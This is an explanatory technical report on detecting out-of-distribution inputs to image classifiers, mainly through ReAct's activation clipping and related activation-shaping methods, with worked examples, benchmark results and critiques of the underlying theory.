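# Clipping, pruning and scaling activations to detect out-of-distribution inputs

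## How can a classifier's output reveal an unfamiliar input?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising that an input to a trained machine-learning model is unlike the data the model learned from. Researchers treat the training examples as draws from a probability distribution. An in-distribution (ID) input is another draw from that distribution, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from somewhere else. Most work on the problem concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes and have no option for "none of these". A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence.

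Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the usual division of unfamiliar inputs into covariate shift and semantic shift. Under a covariate shift, the input looks different from the training data but its label is still valid. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of cats should still label a cartoon cat "cat". Under a semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the training classes, as when the same classifier receives an airplane. Every label it can return is then wrong, so it should return none. The methods in this report are aimed at semantic shift, so "OOD input" here means an input whose true class is none of the training classes. Benchmarks further separate near-OOD classes, which are close in meaning to the training classes (a wolf, for a classifier of dog breeds), from far-OOD ones, such as a close-up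 of gravel.

The system should abstain on an OOD input. A detector computes a score S(x) for each input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, the system accepts the input and returns the classifier's label. If S(x) < λ, it withholds the label and can pass the case to a person. *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) traces this idea to early work on classification with rejection, including a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Setting λ requires no OOD data. An engineer scores a set of ID inputs and picks the λ that lets a chosen share of them through, conventionally 95%.

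The harder choice is the score S. *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (Sun, 2023) first sorts methods by whether they alter training. Some retrain the network to be less confident on outliers, which usually requires outlier examples and, for a large model, a lot of computation. Post-hoc methods leave the trained network as it is and change only what someone computes from it. Sun divides these into methods that score an input using the network's output and methods that score it by how far its internal representation lies from those of the training data. ReAct and its successors belong to the output-based group.

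### From activations to a score

A classifier passes its input through a stack of layers. The last hidden layer produces a list of numbers, the penultimate activations h, one for each hidden unit. In many image networks these are rectified, meaning that a function called a ReLU has replaced every negative value with zero. A final linear layer then turns h into one raw output per class, the logits:

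f = Wh + b

W has a row of weights for each class, and b has a constant for each class, so the logit for class c is the weighted sum of the activations plus b_c. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. When ResNet-50, a standard image network, is trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, h has 2,048 entries and f has 1,000.

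The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability the classifier gives to its top class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score and also showed that a high MSP alone doesn't mean an input is familiar. When a classifier of handwritten digits was given random noise, its average confidence in the predicted digit was 91%. MSP still worked tolerably as a detector there, because a detector only needs to rank real digits above noise, and a randomly picked digit scored higher than a randomly picked noise image about 90% of the time.

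Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced ODIN in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN divides the logits by a constant called the temperature and shifts the input slightly in the direction that raises its top probability. It then uses the maximum softmax probability as before.

Most of the methods that edit activations use a different score by default, the energy score:

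S(x) = log Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines the energy as the negative of this quantity, so familiar inputs have low energy. The sign here follows the convention that a higher score means more in-distribution. Because the exponential grows so fast, S is usually only a little above the largest logit.

The argument for using the energy score instead of MSP is that softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 3 to every logit raises the energy score by exactly 3 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus S, so MSP depends only on the gap between the two. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For one CIFAR-10 image and one photograph of a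 house number, the top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, which barely distinguish the two images, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

Liu and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits tends to be higher for familiar inputs because training raises the logit of the correct class on training examples, which also raises the energy score. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the standard loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when a constant is added to all of an input's logits. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the score separates ID from OOD inputs.

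### Measuring a detector

Two metrics recur in those experiments. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs; lower is better. AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50%, a perfect detector gives 100%, and anything below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to score above ID inputs.

Suppose a test uses 20 ID images and 10 OOD images. For FPR95, the threshold is set so that 19 of the 20 ID images pass. If 4 of the 10 OOD images also pass, FPR95 is 40%. For AUROC, each ID image is paired with each OOD image, which makes 200 pairs. If the ID image has the higher score in 170 of them, AUROC is 85%.

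FPR95 is measured at one threshold, while AUROC averages over all of them, so the two can disagree about which score is better. On the CIFAR-10 network, with photographs of textures as the OOD set, Liu and colleagues found that replacing MSP with the energy score improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. Averaged over six OOD sets, the energy score improved both metrics, lowering FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% and raising AUROC slightly, from 90.90% to 91.88%.

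Neither figure depends on how common OOD inputs are, but their frequency affects what share of a detector's rejections are mistaken. If a detector has an FPR95 of 31% and one input in a hundred is OOD, then out of 10,000 inputs it rejects 69 of the 100 OOD ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Nearly nine in ten of the inputs it rejects are therefore familiar.

### Two inputs with the same logits

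A constructed example with four hidden units and two classes, A and B, shows what a score based on logits can miss. The constants b are zero.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for class A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Weights for class B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Activations h, ID input | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Activations h, OOD input | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

For the ID input, the logit for A is 2 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.5 = 5.25. For the OOD input, it is 0 + 0 + 0.75 + 4.5 = 5.25. The logit for B is 1.5 in both cases. Each input therefore has an MSP of 97.7% and an energy score of log(exp(5.25) + exp(1.5)) = 5.27. Any other score computed from the logits alone would also be the same for both inputs, so no threshold could separate them. The activations also sum to 6 in both cases, but they are spread differently over the units. The ID input gets most of its logit for A from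 units 1 and 2 together, while the OOD input gets nearly all of it from a single large value in unit 4.

Real inputs almost never produce exactly the same logits, as the two in this example do. Sun and colleagues found that the energy score reaches an average AUROC of 86.17% over four OOD sets on ImageNet with ResNet-50, so real logits carry plenty of information about familiarity. In the example, the two activation vectors differ by (2, 2, 0, −4), which both rows of weights multiply to zero. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) point out in *ViM* that every classifier with more hidden units than classes has such directions, which together form the null space of the final layer. Two inputs can differ along them by any amount without any change in the logits. The ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 units feeding 1,000 logits, so it has at least 1,048 independent directions of this kind.

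Detecting an OOD input sometimes requires the information lost there, but that information isn't always enough by itself. Wang and colleagues tested a score that ignores the classes and uses only the angle between an input's activations and the part of the space that affects the logits. With an ImageNet classifier and texture photographs as the OOD set, this score reached an AUROC of 95.50%, higher than the logit-based scores they compared it with. It did worse on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They explain that distinguishing species takes fine, class-specific detail, which a score that ignores the classes discards.

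### Where the methods intervene

*ViM* adds the missing information as a separate term. The methods that followed *ReAct* instead change something before the logits are computed, then calculate an ordinary score, usually the energy score, from the new logits. There are two places to make this change.

ReAct and ASH change the activations, h, while DICE changes the weights, W. ReAct clips h, replacing each activation above a ceiling with the ceiling itself. ASH, which Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prunes h by setting an input's lower activations to zero. Its stronger versions also change the size of the remaining activations. DICE (Sun and Li, 2021) leaves the activations alone and sets selected weights to zero, which researchers call sparsification. Recent papers tend to group all three methods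 together; *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists DICE among activation shaping methods even though it edits weights.

Editing either the activations or the weights can reveal a difference between inputs that the logits would otherwise hide. The final layer is linear, and if it maps the difference between two activation vectors to zero, no later processing of the logits can recover it. Clipping and pruning activations are nonlinear operations that treat a value of 4.5 differently from a value of 2, so two vectors that W could not distinguish before the edit may give different logits after it. Removing weights works more directly because it changes the null space of W. Either edit could still give the difference the wrong sign, raising the OOD score above the ID score.

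The edits need not reduce classification accuracy if the system runs the last layer twice. Sun and Li note that the original layer can supply the label once the detector has accepted an input, so the system uses the edited logits only for the score.

No edit at this layer can distinguish two inputs that have the same h, because every method that starts from h gives them the same score. Li and colleagues came close to this case with a small ResNet trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested on dogs. Training did not require the network to tell cats from dogs, and the activations for the two overlapped heavily. A standard distance-based score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. They also trained linear classifiers directly on the activations of ID and OOD images, which no real detector could do in advance, and even these could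 not cleanly separate the harder OOD sets from ImageNet. Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses these features. I think that is slightly too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate inputs that a linear one can't, but the results do suggest that the activations may lack some of the information a detector needs.

Clipping the largest activations and keeping only the largest activations have both been reported to improve OOD detection substantially, and these results are hard to reconcile. Sun and colleagues found that OOD inputs tend to produce a few unusually large activations. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, with a ceiling that leaves 90% of ID activations unchanged, their method, ReAct, cut the average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 58.41% to 31.43%. Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH on the same kind of network and the same four sets.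 One version, which deletes the lower 90% of each input's activations and enlarges the rest, brought FPR95 down to 22.80%. If the largest activations make an unfamiliar input look familiar, reducing them, as ReAct does, should help, but keeping only them, as ASH does, should make detection worse. Researchers still disagree about which part of such a method matters, and *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) has a section headed "To prune or to scale?".

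## What does clipping high activations do?

ReAct, short for "rectified activations", puts a ceiling on the penultimate activations and leaves the rest of the network as it is. To set it up, an engineer needs a trained classifier and some ID images:

1. Run the ID images through the network and record their penultimate activations.
2. Pool the values from all images and all units, and take a high percentile of them as the ceiling c.
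3. Score ID images with the ceiling in place, and set the threshold λ from those scores.

When a new input arrives, the detector clips its activations h at c, and the unchanged final layer turns the result into logits:

h′ = min(h, c), unit by unit

f′ = Wh′ + b

The detector computes its score from f′ instead of f. Sun and colleagues use the energy score by default because it has no settings to tune, though they found that clipping also helps MSP and ODIN.

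A percentile of p = 90 means 90% of ID activations lie below the ceiling c. With 1,000 images and the 2,048 units of a ResNet-50, the pooled list has 2,048,000 values, about 1,843,000 of which are below c. Raising the percentile raises the ceiling, so clipping changes the activations less. With an infinite ceiling, the method is the ordinary energy score.

Researchers had capped activations before ReAct. Sun and colleagues mention ReLU6, a capping function used to help networks learn sparse features. ReAct applies its cap only after training, and only to compute the score.

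### The activation pattern behind the method

Sun and colleagues arrived at the ceiling by comparing how individual units respond to familiar and unfamiliar images. They gave a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet both ImageNet images and plant photographs from iNaturalist, and plotted the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activation in the penultimate layer. For ImageNet images, both were nearly constant across units. For iNaturalist images, the means varied much more and were positively skewed, with a few units averaging far above the rest. The means were skewed in the same way for the three other OOD sets in their ImageNet experiment, and random-noise images produced a similar pattern.

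A large activation raises the logit of every class that has a positive weight on that unit. A few very active units can therefore give an image a high energy score even if it belongs to none of the classes. Clipping their activations at a ceiling should lower the score, and it should have little effect on ID images if their activations seldom exceed that ceiling.

Units have similar mean activations on ID images, which also gives some support to using one ceiling for all of them. If every unit has about the same range on familiar images, a value that is extreme for one unit is extreme for the others. Gao, He and colleagues (2025), in *TSRE*, object that a shared ceiling doesn't account for differences between units. They contrast ReAct with a later method, BATS, which gives each unit its own range, centred on that unit's mean over the training data. BATS moves any activation outside the range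 to the nearest end, so it raises unusually low values as well as lowering unusually high ones. Gao and colleagues think this is still too crude, because a single unit's activations are often skewed and a symmetric range fits them badly.

### Clipping the two example inputs

The two inputs in the constructed example had identical logits and therefore identical scores. A ceiling of c = 2 is just high enough to leave the ID input's activations unchanged.

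| | ID input | OOD input |
|---|---|---|
| Activations before clipping | (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1.5, 4.5) |
| Activations after clipping | (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 1.5, 2) |
| Logit for A after clipping | 5.25 | 2.75 |
| Logit for B after clipping | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Energy score before clipping | 5.27 | 5.27 |
| Energy score after clipping | 5.27 | 3.00 |

Any threshold between 3.00 and 5.27 now separates the two. The change in the logits has a simple general form:

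f′ = f − W max(h − c, 0)

For each activation above the ceiling, clipping subtracts the excess times the unit's weight for a class from that class's logit. The OOD input has an excess of 2.5 in unit 4, which has a weight of 1 for class A and 0 for class B, so the logit for A falls by 2.5 and the logit for B doesn't change. If the weight is negative, clipping raises the logit. For example, if unit 4 had a weight of −1 for class B, that logit would rise from −3 to −0.5. But the energy score depends mostly on the largest logit, which is often the largest because of large activations with positive weights, which clipping reduces.

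Clipping leaves the ID input in the example unchanged, but in a real network it lowers the scores of ID images too. At p = 90, one in ten ID activations exceeds the ceiling, or about 205 of the 2,048 units for an average ImageNet image. With a ceiling of 1, the ID score in the example also drops, from 5.27 to 3.13, while the OOD score drops from 5.27 to 1.97. The method works only if OOD inputs lose more of their score than ID inputs. The threshold also has to be computed from clipped scores, because one computed from unclipped scores would reject too many ID images.

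Clipping does not guarantee that OOD inputs will lose more. Suppose a second ID input has activations (4.5, 0.75, 0, 0), perhaps because it is an unusually clear picture of class A and unit 1 responds strongly to that class. Its logit for A is also 5.25. With c = 2, its score falls to 2.81, below the clipped OOD input's 3.00, so the two are now in the wrong order. Clipping would also leave an OOD input unchanged if its high logit came from many moderate activations, all below c. Whether ReAct works therefore depends on how often OOD inputs produce very large activations compared with ID inputs, which can only be determined by measuring real networks.

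Clipping lowers the logits of familiar inputs, but it doesn't have to change their labels, because the system can still classify accepted inputs from their unclipped activations. When Sun and colleagues used the clipped activations for classification instead, accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 75.08% to 73.75% at p = 90.

### The original ImageNet experiment

The main test of ReAct used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and four OOD sets from *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021). For three of the sets, Huang and Li chose classes they believed ImageNet lacked: 110 plant classes from iNaturalist and 50 classes from each of two scene collections, SUN and Places. They sampled 10,000 images from each of the three collections. The fourth set was all of Textures, 5,640 photographs of patterns such as stripes and honeycombs.

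Sun and colleagues used images of random noise as stand-in OOD data to choose p = 90, which gave a ceiling of c = 1.0. They then compared the energy score with and without clipping on the same network. All figures are percentages.

| OOD set | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 | 20.38 | 89.95 | 96.22 |
| SUN | 59.26 | 24.20 | 85.89 | 94.20 |
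| Places | 64.92 | 33.85 | 82.86 | 91.58 |
| Textures | 53.72 | 47.30 | 85.99 | 89.80 |
| Average | 58.41 | 31.43 | 86.17 | 92.95 |

On iNaturalist, the unclipped detector accepted about 5,570 of the 10,000 plant photographs, while ReAct accepted about 2,040. The gains on SUN and Places were nearly as large. On Textures, FPR95 fell by only 6.42 points, and ReAct still accepted almost half of the images. The unit means for Textures were strongly skewed, like those of the other three sets, so skew alone doesn't predict how much clipping will help.

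The paper's headline reduction of 25.05% is the difference in percentage points between ReAct and ODIN, the best earlier method in the comparison. The average reduction is 26.98 points against the energy score without clipping, a comparison that isolates the effect of clipping.

These results are from 2021, on the test sets of that time. Sun and colleagues called them state of the art, but Sun called them "competitive" when reprinting the same tables in a dissertation two years later. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026), ReAct's AUROC with a ResNet-50 was still about 95% on iNaturalist but only about 73% on a harder set.

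The test sets also contained many images that weren't OOD. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) checked 400 random images from each of several popular sets for objects from ImageNet's classes. It found such objects in 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images, 25.6% of Textures and 59.5% of Places. Some of the overlap was in the class names. Places and the SUN selection both include "hayfield" and "cornfield", and ImageNet has classes for hay and corn.

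The benchmark counts it as an error when a detector accepts a photograph of a hayfield and labels it "hay". This makes the Places result especially hard to interpret. ReAct accepted 33.85% of the Places images, although well over half of them show something from an ImageNet class. Even if every image it accepted was one of those, it must have rejected others that make up more than a fifth of the whole set. The benchmark therefore counts some rejections of images with familiar content, often in the background, as successes. This problem affects the iNaturalist figures much less, and the improvement there was the largest of the four datasets.

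### Smaller gains on CIFAR

Sun and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. ResNet-18 is shallower than ResNet-50 and has 512 units in its penultimate layer. They again set the ceiling at the 90th percentile and used six OOD sets: house numbers (SVHN), three sets of scenes from the LSUN and iSUN collections, Textures, and Places365. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

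| OOD set | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10, ReAct | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 54.41 | 49.77 | 81.74 | 70.81 |
| LSUN-Crop | 10.19 | 16.99 | 34.78 | 39.99 |
| LSUN-Resize | 23.45 | 17.94 | 73.57 | 54.47 |
| iSUN | 27.52 | 20.84 | 73.36 | 51.89 |
| Textures | 55.23 | 47.96 | 85.87 | 59.15 |
| Places365 | 42.77 | 43.97 | 82.23 | 81.33 |
| Average | 35.60 | 32.91 | 71.93 | 59.61 |

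On CIFAR-10, clipping reduced FPR95 by a modest 2.69 points on average and raised average AUROC from 93.57% to 94.27%. The energy score started from a lower error rate there than on ImageNet, but that doesn't account for the smaller gain, because clipping also removed a smaller share of the false acceptances: under 8%, compared with 46% on ImageNet. The ImageNet and CIFAR networks differ in depth, image size and number of classes, among other things, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these matters. The two CIFAR networks share an architecture and a training schedule, and clipping removed 17% of the false acceptances for the one with 100 classes.

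Clipping also made detection worse on LSUN-Crop, where FPR95 rose by 6.80 points with the CIFAR-10 network and by 5.21 points with the CIFAR-100 network, and AUROC fell with both. Without clipping, the energy score had done better on LSUN-Crop than on any other OOD set. The claim by Sun and colleagues that ReAct consistently improves detection holds for their averages but not for every OOD set.

Both CIFAR networks gained most on Textures, the set where the ImageNet ResNet-50 gained least. For the CIFAR-100 network, FPR95 on Textures fell by 26.72 points. Sun and colleagues also tried ReAct on MobileNet-v2, a light network for mobile devices that was also trained on ImageNet, and its FPR95 on Textures fell from 58.05% to 38.42%. Because these gains are much larger than ResNet-50's, the texture photographs alone can't explain why ResNet-50 gained so little.

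## Why does clipping help?

Sun and colleagues argue mathematically that clipping should, on average, lower the scores of OOD inputs more than those of ID inputs. They first compare how much activation clipping removes from ID and OOD inputs, then work out how this difference affects the logits.

### The expected loss per unit

Take a single unit in the penultimate layer. Sun and colleagues model its value on ID images as a rectified Gaussian: draw a number x from a bell curve with centre μ and standard deviation σ, and replace it with zero if it is negative. The rectification imitates a ReLU, so the model doesn't cover networks whose penultimate activations can be negative. Clipping at c removes x − c when x is above the ceiling and nothing otherwise. On average it removes

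σφ(u) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(u)), with u = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u, and 1 − Φ(u) is the area to the right of u, which is the share of activations above the ceiling. The two terms come from writing x − c as (x − μ) − (c − μ) and averaging each part over the values above c.

With μ = 0.5, c = 1 and σ = 0.5, about 16% of activations exceed the ceiling, and clipping lowers the average activation by 0.121 − 0.079, or about 0.04. If σ is 1 instead, 31% exceed it and the reduction is 0.352 − 0.154, or about 0.20. Doubling the spread makes the reduction nearly five times as large because it puts more activations far above the ceiling, and clipping doesn't change the low ones.

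For OOD images, the model has to reproduce the pattern in which a few units average far above the rest. Each OOD dataset gives every unit its own centre, and the unit's activations scatter around it. The centres have a long right tail, so the activations pooled over all of them have one too. Sun and colleagues describe the pooled values with an epsilon-skew-normal distribution, a bell curve whose left half has width (1 + ε)σ and whose right half has width (1 − ε)σ. A negative ε stretches the right side. The average loss becomes

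(1 − ε)²σφ(v) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)(1 − Φ(v)), with v = (c − μ)/((1 − ε)σ)

Setting ε = 0 gives back the first formula. The table shows the average loss for μ = 0.5 and c = 1.

| | No skew (ε = 0) | Positive skew (ε = −0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| σ = 1 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

If ID activations are narrow and symmetric (σ = 0.5, ε = 0) and OOD activations are wide and skewed (σ = 1, ε = −0.4), clipping removes more than ten times as much activation from an OOD unit as from an ID unit. These values illustrate the formulas and are not estimates from a real network.

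The same formulas also give the average activation after clipping. With these settings, the ID average falls from 0.54 to 0.50 and the OOD average from 1.18 to 0.70, so the OOD average is higher both before and after clipping. Yet on ImageNet, even the unclipped energy score usually ranks ID images above OOD ones, which would not happen if logits simply rose with average activation. ID images must therefore get their high logits from something the formulas leave out, probably which units are active. For example, a picture of a dog activates units that have large weights for a dog class.

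The model also doesn't explain why the ceiling should be high. With the same settings, lowering c widens the difference between the OOD and ID losses all the way down to c = 0, where no activation is left and every input has the same score. In the ImageNet experiment, lowering the ceiling from the 90th to the 65th percentile reduced average AUROC to 74.14%, which is worse than not clipping. SCALE, a later method that enlarges activations instead of capping them, is based on different assumptions about these distributions.

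### From activations to logits

Let δ be how much more clipping removes from a unit on OOD inputs than on ID inputs. Sun and colleagues assume that δ is positive and the same for every unit. The extra drop in the logit for class k is then δ times the sum of that class's weights. If that sum is positive for every class, clipping lowers every logit more on OOD inputs than on ID inputs, on average.

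A uniform δ is hard to reconcile with the skewed pattern that inspired the method. The derivation uses one because its model averages over many possible OOD datasets, and any unit might be extreme in some of them. In a particular dataset, only certain units are extreme, and the effect of clipping on a class's logit depends on the class's weights for those units. Suppose that in the constructed example the weight of unit 4 for class A were −1 instead of 1. The weights for A would still have a positive sum, 1.5, but clipping the OOD input's fourth activation from 4.5 to 2 would raise the logit for A from −3.75 to −1.25 and the energy score from 1.51 to 1.56.

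It is also doubtful that the class sums in the derivation are all positive. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) reports that in its network, each unit's weights add up to almost exactly zero over the classes. It attributes this to small initial weights and to weight decay, a training penalty that pulls weights towards zero. If this holds for every unit, the class sums must themselves add up to zero, so they can't all be positive.

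Sun and colleagues get around this by adding a positive constant a to every entry of W, which they correctly say leaves the class probabilities unchanged. It does change the energy score, however, because it adds a times the sum of the activations to every logit:

S_new(x) = S(x) + a Σ_j h_j

In the constructed example with c = 2, the ID input's clipped activations sum to 6 and the OOD input's to 3.5. Adding 1 to every weight raises the ID score from 5.27 to 11.27 and the OOD score from 3.00 to 6.50. The gap more than doubles, although no probability has changed. If the added constant is large enough, the score mostly measures the total of the clipped activations.

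Sun and colleagues note that positive sums are sufficient but not necessary, and that their main experiments don't use them. They also found that adding the constant improved detection, and they take this as support for the theory. The improvement could equally mean that the total of the clipped activations is itself informative.

### Does batch normalization cause the extreme activations?

The derivation assumes that activations are skewed. To explain the skew, Sun and colleagues point to batch normalization (BatchNorm), a step in many image networks that keeps activations on a common scale. During training, BatchNorm subtracts the mean of a unit's values, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The network also keeps running estimates of the mean and variance, which it uses for every input after training.

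The stored estimates describe ID data and may not suit other data. Suppose a unit's values average 10 on ID images, with a standard deviation of 2, but average 16 on a set of plant photographs. After normalization with the stored estimates, the ID average is 0 and the plant average is 3, so later layers receive unusually high values for the plant photographs.

Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored estimates with ones computed from a batch of OOD images. The unit means for iNaturalist became nearly constant, as they are for ImageNet images. The table gives AUROC in percent.

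| OOD set | Energy | ReAct | OOD batch statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 96.22 | 99.59 |
| SUN | 85.89 | 94.20 | 99.09 |
| Places | 82.86 | 91.58 | 98.32 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 89.80 | 91.43 |

The SUN and Places rows follow the labels in the paper's main results. The published table for this experiment swaps the two labels, as does its reprint in Sun's dissertation. This is probably a labelling mistake, because the table's energy and ReAct figures match the main results only if the labels are exchanged. The figures for batch statistics can't be checked this way because the main results don't include them.

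This can't be deployed as a detector because it needs a batch of images already known to be OOD. Sun and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what ReAct could achieve. It is also an imperfect test of their explanation. Subtracting a batch's mean removes whatever its images have in common. For a batch of plants, that includes part of the network's response to plants, even features that resemble those of an ImageNet class. Normalizing a batch of in-distribution dog images by its own statistics might lower their high scores in the same way. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from correcting a mismatch.

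Networks without BatchNorm provide a better test. GroupNorm computes its statistics separately for each image, and WeightNorm rescales the weights without using activation statistics, so neither relies on stored ID estimates. Even so, Sun and colleagues found that unit activations in such networks were still much more irregular on OOD images. Clipping helped both networks on average over the four OOD sets (all figures in percent):

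| Normalization | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchNorm | 58.41 | 31.43 | 86.17 | 92.95 |
| WeightNorm | 50.34 | 26.80 | 87.62 | 93.76 |
| GroupNorm | 66.28 | 51.58 | 85.38 | 87.48 |

With WeightNorm, clipping removed 47% of the false acceptances, about the same share as with BatchNorm, so mismatched BatchNorm estimates can't be the whole cause. The WeightNorm network gained most on Textures, where its FPR95 fell from 61.65% to 13.74%. With GroupNorm, clipping removed only 22% of the false acceptances. On Textures, it improved that network's FPR95 from 69.17% to 62.50% but lowered its AUROC from 83.22% to 81.76%. The type of normalization may therefore affect how much clipping helps, even if it doesn't create the extreme activations by itself.

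Sun and colleagues suggest more broadly that every network adapts to ID data during training and behaves abnormally on other data. This explanation fits all three networks, but it doesn't predict which will gain most from clipping.

Familiar images can produce extreme values too, so a very large value inside a network doesn't prove that the input is unfamiliar. *Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020) found activations above 14 standard deviations in about one in 61 mini-batches, the small groups of images used in each training step. The remaining values closely followed a bell curve. Such outliers also distort the means and variances that BatchNorm computes during training. These measurements come from convolutional layers, so they don't show how often penultimate activations are extreme.

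### Inputs far from the training data

Another possible cause is the way ReLU networks extrapolate. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the softmax probability of one class close to 100%. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As the multiplier grows, the scaled input eventually enters a region it never leaves. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by an ever larger margin. The proof requires only that no two classes have the same linear function in that region.

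The activations can grow without limit in the same way, and a ceiling prevents this. In the constructed example with c = 2, the logit for class A cannot exceed 2 × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 1) = 7. But the bounded score can still be too high, because an input that drives all four units past the ceiling reaches this maximum and has an energy score of 7.01, well above the ID input's 5.27.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues note that pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled up forever. A plant photograph from iNaturalist has the same pixel range as one from ImageNet, so its high activations need another explanation.

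In experiments with real images, representations tend to shrink as inputs become less familiar. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) applied increasing rotation or noise to images and measured the signal passing through each layer of two networks, a small one trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. As the distortion increased, the signal in the later layers became weaker, and the networks' predictions moved towards a constant close to the best guess they could make without seeing the input.

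Kang and colleagues attribute the weaker signal to a mismatch between distorted inputs and each layer's weights. After training, the weights respond most strongly to the directions along which familiar inputs mostly lie. The more an input is distorted, the less it lies along these directions, so less of its signal gets through and the network's constants dominate the output.

This doesn't refute ReAct's account. Kang and colleagues studied covariate shift, while ReAct is meant for new classes. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to mislead the network. And an activation vector can have a small length but contain an extreme value. For example, (0, 0, 0.5, 3) has a length of 3.04 and the constructed ID input (2, 2, 1.5, 0.5) has a length of 3.24, but only the shorter vector has an activation above 2.

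### The absence of familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer tested new classes and also found weaker activations. They studied detectors that score an input by its largest logit, which is close to the energy score. They argue that these detectors succeed mainly because novel images lack familiar features, which they call the familiarity hypothesis. Training produces units that respond to patterns useful for recognising the known classes. A new kind of object contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer units with positive weights and its largest logit is lower.

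They trained a DenseNet, another kind of image network, on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. Images from the known classes had about 10 activations above 1 on average, compared with about 6 for images from the four new classes. Images from the new classes had fewer activations above every threshold except the very lowest.

These counts contradict the first step of ReAct's theory, at least for this network. To find the total amount that clipping removes from an image, we can move a threshold upwards from c and add up the number of activations still above it. For the constructed OOD input, one activation stays above the threshold from 2 to 4.5, so clipping removes 2.5. If novel images have fewer activations above every threshold beyond c, clipping must remove less from them. δ would then be negative on average, and the theory would predict that clipping harms detection.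 Dietterich and Guyer didn't try clipping, so whether it would harm detection is unknown.

Differences in the experiments' data or measurements might explain the conflict. The new classes in this test came from the same image collection as the known ones, whereas the OOD sets in the ImageNet experiment came from other collections. Dietterich and Guyer counted the active units in each image, while Sun and colleagues averaged each unit over a whole dataset.

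Units' mean activations over a dataset can be skewed just because the dataset is narrow. Suppose each of ten units has an activation of 5 for a different one of ten classes and 0 for the rest. Over a balanced set of images, every unit averages 0.5. Over images of a single class, one unit averages 5 and the others 0, even if every image is in-distribution. The ImageNet test images cover 1,000 classes and the iNaturalist set contains only plants, so some of the skew in the unit means may come from iNaturalist's narrower range. Plotting the unit means for ImageNet's dog images alone would help show how much.

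Dietterich and Guyer tested whether the missing features belong to the objects by training another network on eight kinds of object and testing it on seven others. They blurred the object in each familiar photograph, leaving the background sharp, to find the units that became less active. Among these, the units with positive weights accounted for nearly all the variation in the scores of 857 novel images. In the novel image with the lowest maximum logit, these positive-weight units made that logit 6.23 lower than in an average familiar image of the same class, while all other units together lowered it by about 1.29.

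Blurring also made familiar objects harder for the detector to distinguish from novel ones. AUROC against novel objects was 67.1% for sharp familiar images and 54.0% for blurred ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports the hypothesis and exposes a practical weakness, since the detector may reject a familiar object as new when most of it is hidden.

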